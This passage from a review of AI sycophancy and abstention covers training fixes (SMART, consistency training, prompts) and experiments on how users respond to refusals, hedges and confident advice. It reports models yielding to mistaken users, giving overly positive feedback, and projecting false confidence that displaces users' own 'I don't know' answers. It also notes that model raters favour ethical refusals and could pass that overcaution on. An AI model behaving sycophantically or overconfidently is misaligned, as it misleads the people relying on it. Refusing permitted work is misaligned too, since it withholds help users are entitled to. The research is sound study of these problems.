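A developer can also reward the model for answering correctly, whether or not the answer agrees with the user. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SMART. The model explores several lines of reasoning, trying more branches where it is less certain about the next step. It gets a reward for each step that reduces uncertainty about the answer, and another if the final answer is right. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely.

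The reward for a step is the drop in entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are. If two answers start out equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If a step makes one of them 90% likely, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, so the reward is 0.53 before scaling. A step towards a wrong answer can also reduce entropy, which is why the reward for the final answer matters.

Beigi and colleagues tested whether the training made models reject correct suggestions. They took 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly and had the user hesitantly suggest the right answer, in the form "I think the answer is X, I am not sure". The table shows how often the models accepted the right answer, alongside how accurate they were when a question included the user's mistaken view.

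| Method | Mistral-7B: right despite a misleading user | Mistral-7B: accepted the right suggestion | Qwen2.5-7B: right despite a misleading user | Qwen2.5-7B: accepted the right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 9% | 61% | 8% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 24% | 27% | 22% | 47% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 31% | 36% | 37% | 50% |
| SMART | 43% | 65% | 50% | 80% |

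After fine-tuning on artificial examples that taught them to disagree with incorrect users, the three models tested, including LLaMA2-7B, accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections. SMART models accepted 64.8% to 79.6% and also resisted misleading users better. With the step-by-step prompt, the models also accepted many corrections but had almost no resistance to misleading users.

The paper doesn't give the original models' acceptance rate, so the damage from fine-tuning is hard to measure. The user also gave no evidence for the right answer, so by Ma and colleagues' definitions, accepting it is closer to yielding that happens to help than to updating from evidence. The result is still useful, because a model may recognise a right answer that it failed to produce, but it doesn't show that SMART makes a model better at judging documents or arguments.

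### Training a model to answer as if the hint were absent

Consistency training teaches a model to ignore a user's hint about the answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, first had each model answer a plain question. They then added a sentence in which the user preferred a wrong answer, and trained the model to give its original reply to this longer prompt. Because the current model produces the target replies, nobody has to write them separately.

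A variant trains the model's internal activity instead of its words. It pushes the activity on the longer prompt towards that on the plain one, over the closing text that both prompts share. Before training any model this way, Irpan and colleagues copied the plain prompt's activity into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the longer prompt. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%.

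The experiments used four Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both kinds of consistency training reduced sycophancy about equally well. Training on the replies did not lower accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of academic questions.

In Irpan and colleagues' training and tests, the user's suggestion was always wrong, so ignoring it never did harm. If the suggestion is right and the model's original answer is wrong, the same method trains the model to keep its wrong answer. Irpan and colleagues note that their method, unlike an earlier one, also enforces consistency on questions the model gets wrong. They acknowledge that models might learn to ignore too much information, and that their tests were not exhaustive.

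Whether a model should ignore suggestions depends on who makes them. Suppose a company's model answers 60 of 100 questions about its products correctly. Customers who suggest an answer are right 30% of the time, and engineers are right 90% of the time. A model that never changes its answers gets 60 right with either group, while one that always accepts the suggestion gets 30 right with customers and 90 with engineers.

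Consistency training therefore suits hints that carry no information, such as "I like answer A". When the prompt adds a test result or a passage from a manual, the model should be trained to give the answer that the new information supports. Developers could train on both kinds of example, much as Ma and colleagues did in joint training, and then test the model on sources and subjects it hasn't seen.

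### Telling a model not to be agreeable

Adding an instruction to the prompt avoids retraining but can have the same side effect. Shapira and colleagues tried two such instructions. In the reflective prompt, they asked the model to consider whether the user's claim is correct before agreeing, and to point out errors gently. In the assertive prompt, they told it to put truth above approval, treat claims as hypotheses and not change an answer merely because the user pushes back.

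Both prompts mention only the user, but when they made a model less likely to adopt the user's answer, they also tended to make it less likely to adopt one from an expert, a textbook or a tool. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open models, where the researchers also included steering. These correlations don't mean that the two reductions were equally large.

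Models also differ in this way without any special prompt. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. Half of the questions paired a wrong initial answer with a correct suggestion. If the rates cover both halves, as the paper's chart indicates, a model that accepted every correct suggestion and no wrong ones would adopt 50% of them. In that case, Opus rejected at least 46% of the source's correct suggestions, and Sonnet accepted at least 96% of the source's wrong ones.

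Which model behaved better depends on how far it should trust the source. Following a textbook is usually sensible, even if the textbook is wrong in a particular case. But in most of these prompts, the model saw only a sentence reporting what the textbook said, which a user could misremember or invent. Some of Opus's caution may therefore be reasonable, although Shapira and colleagues point out that Opus was also far less likely than Sonnet to change its answer when a change was warranted.

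The table shows how the two instructions affected the small open models. The first three rows give the percentage of questions on which the model gave in to a mistaken user, and the last two give its accuracy on ordinary questions.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: no instruction / reflective / assertive | Qwen2.5-7B: no instruction / reflective / assertive |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer or doubts the right one | 57 / 22 / 43 | 51 / 48 / 44 |
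| User pushes back after the answer | 85 / 25 / 47 | 38 / 32 / 36 |
| User gives an argument for a wrong answer | 90 / 79 / 90 | 72 / 70 / 75 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 57 / 36 / 55 | 68 / 58 / 52 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 62 / 37 / 54 | 40 / 22 / 20 |

The reflective prompt made Llama much less likely to yield to pressure but had little effect on Qwen. It also lowered Llama's accuracy on questions with no user claim to resist, by 21 points on MMLU and 25 on TriviaQA. Llama did not lose accuracy on the harder MMLU-Pro, so the prompt may have changed the form of its replies rather than its ability to work out the answers. A developer who tested only for sycophancy would miss the drop in accuracy.

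The prompts also affected other kinds of sycophancy unevenly. With the reflective prompt, Llama's rate of overly positive feedback on users' work fell from 49% to 25%. But Llama still validated users or accepted their framing in more than 90% of replies to requests for personal advice.

Neither instruction helped much when the user argued for a wrong answer. The assertive prompt tells the model not to change its answer merely because of pushback, but even a bad argument gives it something more to consider. A developer should therefore test a model with good and bad arguments for both right and wrong answers, and measure how often it changes its answer in each case.

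## How do people react to refusals and expressions of doubt?

Most tests of these fixes score the model's replies but don't measure how people react to them. But a hedge helps only if the reader acts on it, and someone who gets a refusal may turn to a worse source. Users' reactions also shape later models, because developers train them on user ratings.

### How refusals compare with wrong answers

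In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States an AI system's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers in advance, some correct and some deliberately false. The refusals were also scripted and read "I'm unable to answer that question."

One group saw no refusals, two groups each saw 2, and two each saw 4. Within each pair, one group got only the refusal, and the other also got a reason: the system had found too little relevant information or conflicting information. In every group, half of the remaining replies were correct and half were false. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were with each reply and how accurate they thought each answer was.

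| Reply | Satisfaction | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | about 3.8 | about 3.9 |
| False answer | about 3.0 | about 3.1 |
| Refusal, 2 in 18, no reason | 1.23 | not asked |
| Refusal, 2 in 18, with a reason | 1.91 | not asked |
| Refusal, 4 in 18, no reason | 1.24 | not asked |
| Refusal, 4 in 18, with a reason | 1.41 | not asked |

The first two rows are approximate, since they combine the published averages with the published differences between correct and false answers.

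People were more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal, even though they rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than correct ones. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depends on more than perceived accuracy. That is probably right, but participants rated the false answers 3.1 for accuracy, close to the middle of the scale, so many must have believed them or been unsure. The experiment doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know to be false.

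Giving a reason raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when refusals were rare, but by only 0.18 points when they were frequent, a gain that could be due to chance. The groups with more refusals also saw each stock reason twice instead of once, and this repetition may have contributed to the smaller gain. Their refusal rate was still only 22% (4 in 18), while the Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained with TruthRL abstained on 37% of factual questions even when it had documents to consult.

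Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.38 in the group that received no refusals and 3.21 in the group that received two refusals with explanations. The published figures imply that the second group rated the other 16 replies about 3.37 on average, so the two refusals account for almost all of the difference. The five groups did not differ significantly in their opinion of the system as a whole, measured by combining 13 ratings of qualities such as competence and trustworthiness.

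People with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a strong wish for definite answers, were an exception. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for correct and false answers differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure. A company that removed refusals to please these users would expose them to more errors, which they are less likely to spot.

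Nahar and colleagues also found that refusing some questions did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate, as it might have if people took refusals as a sign of care. But participants had no reason to trust the other answers more, because half of them were false however often the system refused. If a system refused mainly where it would have been wrong, its remaining answers would be more reliable, but the experiment didn't test whether users would notice.

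Satisfaction is also a poor guide to what people do next. Participants rated the replies but didn't use them for anything, and they couldn't rephrase a question after a refusal. In practice, people may look up the correct answer after a refusal that annoyed them, or act on a false answer that pleased them. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI persona invented answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted more than half of those answers.

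### Relying less and relying better

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish trust, a state of mind, from reliance, which is what a person does. Overreliance includes accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance includes ignoring a right one. A hedge that makes people more suspicious of everything reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. People rely better, rather than just less, when they reject wrong answers more often than right ones, just as a model abstains well when it withholds mainly wrong answers.

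*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on hedges, a preregistered study of 404 people. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. Based on an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to less overreliance on wrong answers, though some overreliance remained. Impersonal doubt, as in "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

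Microsoft has since included first-person hedges in its design guidance. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with actual users.

Small differences in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how many people would rely on an answer after different openings. Only 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", while the rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 92% for "I'm quite sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 people per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be only four people. The difference between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is harder to attribute to chance, even though a model might use the two interchangeably.

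These figures also show that a misplaced hedge can keep people from using a right answer. If almost nobody relies on an answer that begins "I'm not sure", starting a right answer with those words is almost as wasteful as refusing to give it. The unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues studied barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones, so readers who took every hedge seriously would discard many good answers.

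Other warnings have reduced people's reliance on models without making it better judged. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people worked on logic problems and estimated numbers from images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, others saw highlighting on the words the model was least certain about, and others got advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but none generally made people better at telling when to rely on the model. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on it badly.

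According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust in an answer that the cited source barely supports.

### The same hedge in another language

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English, and speakers of other languages hedge at different rates. Japanese speakers, for example, routinely use the equivalents of "I think" and "maybe", so a listener may not take them as signs of doubt.

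*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with the opening of an AI reply, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

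People relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones, whether the opening expressed weak, moderate or strong certainty. The table shows how often people relied on replies that opened with strong certainty, and how often two models were wrong when they used such wording on a broad set of academic questions.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
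| GPT-4o wrong when strongly worded | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B wrong when strongly worded | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate the chance that a person relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. For GPT-4o, the result is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. For Llama, it is 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

The comparison doesn't account for how often a model uses strong wording. GPT-4o used weak wording in 59% of its Japanese replies, so a Japanese speaker would see fewer strongly worded errors than these figures suggest. The product also combines trivia questions with academic ones, and is valid only if people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. This was necessarily true in the experiment, because participants saw only the opening words and had no answer to judge. The results therefore measure how much people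 rely on a phrase, but give little evidence of how well they choose when to rely on an answer.

A developer can't translate a set of tested English hedges and expect them to work equally well. Leaving hedges out is no safer, because people tend to rely on a plain statement even more than on one that claims certainty. The models date from 2024 and wrote these phrases because the prompt showed them examples, so current systems may use strong wording at different rates.

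### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A confident answer can also affect whether people admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

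Some participants had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time. In some groups, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining earned nothing. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | No | 36% | 6% |
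| 1b: recorded advice on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2: also asks for confidence | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2: also asks for confidence | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: repeats the payment rule at each question | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3: repeats the payment rule at each question | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appears automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice appears automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it, so the advice must have replaced correct answers as well as admissions of ignorance. In the second experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

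People were more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice less often, and their accuracy with AI rose from 7–11% to 14–17%. But they still answered far too often. The rates from the third experiment imply that the average participant lost about 3 cents over six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

The payments match TruthRL's reward, under which answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the second experiment, participants who had AI advice and money at stake reported an average confidence of 74, so by their own estimate they were right to answer most questions. They misjudged the advice more than the payment rule, which may be why money did so little to restore "I don't know" answers.

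Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the effect can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of the same questions correctly, so people used to such models had some reason to expect good advice. With a reliable model, declining less often could be the better choice, but the experiments don't test that case. They also can't distinguish lower reliance from better reliance, because ignoring advice that is almost always wrong nearly always helps.

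The experiments also lack two useful comparisons. No group got the same wrong answers from a person or a website, so the effect may not be specific to AI. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't compare confident advice with hedged advice or with "I don't know". If the model had abstained on these questions, people would have had no answer to copy, and more of them might have declined to answer too, but that would need testing.

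### What ratings teach the next model

Suppose a developer trains a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, then trains it again on user ratings after release. If users give the abstentions low ratings, the second round of training can undo the first.

The ratings in Nahar and colleagues' experiment show how strong this pressure could be. If satisfaction were the reward and a model had a probability q of being right, answering would earn about

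3.0 + 0.75q

on average. Even an answer that is certain to be wrong would earn 3.0, while the best-received refusals earned 1.91. The three-way reward places an abstention above a wrong answer. These ratings reverse that order, so no abstention threshold is low enough for declining to pay. The model would learn to guess every time.

Real training is less crude, since developers give raters guidelines and combine ratings with other rewards. People's opinion of the system as a whole also held steady when it refused, so training on ratings of whole sessions might discourage abstention less than training on ratings of single replies. Nahar and colleagues warn that training on ratings could discourage abstention, but they did not train a model on the ratings they collected. Such training could also weaken other fixes. For instance, people approved of balanced political answers slightly less than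 of answers that argued only for their own side, so training on their ratings could gradually bring back one-sided answers.

Developers often replace human raters with a language model, which is cheaper, but the model's ratings have biases of their own. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared the two on 49,938 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two models' replies to their prompt and pick the better one. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs. The table gives the number of wins for every 100 losses, leaving out ties.

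| Type of reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 109 | 105 | 109 |
| Answer with a caveat about the model's limitations | 77 | 91 | 83 |
| Refusal because of a limitation | 35 | 45 | 37 |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 16 | 62 | 46 |

Users disliked ethical refusals most, but when Llama and GPT-4o judged the replies, ethical refusals did better than refusals that cited a limitation. With length and a few other features of the two replies held constant, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A refusal that cited a limitation lowered it by 20 points with users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

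The choice of rater changes what the next model learns. User ratings would push it to comply with requests it should refuse on policy grounds. Ratings from GPT-4o would do this less strongly, but Pasch warns that models that favour such refusals could pass the preference on to the models they help train, even where it makes them less useful. A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance would gain little by replacing users with a model judge, because both judge models penalised refusals that cited a limitation about as much as users did, or more.

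Neither kind of rating shows whether a refusal was justified. People will probably vote against a refusal whether they asked for help with a crime or asked a harmless question that the model misread. Pasch did not separate these cases, and sorted the replies with a classifier that was 88% accurate. To keep training from removing abstention, a developer needs to score whether an answer is correct and whether a refusal is warranted separately from how much people liked the reply, as Nahar and colleagues recommend for evaluation.

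Users penalised outright refusals much more than answers that admitted a limitation and then went on to help. Refusals had 35 wins per 100 losses, compared with 77 for the partial answers. Some of that difference may come from the questions, since a model can't give a useful partial answer to every question it can't fully answer. When it can, later training on ratings is less likely to eliminate the partial answer than a refusal.
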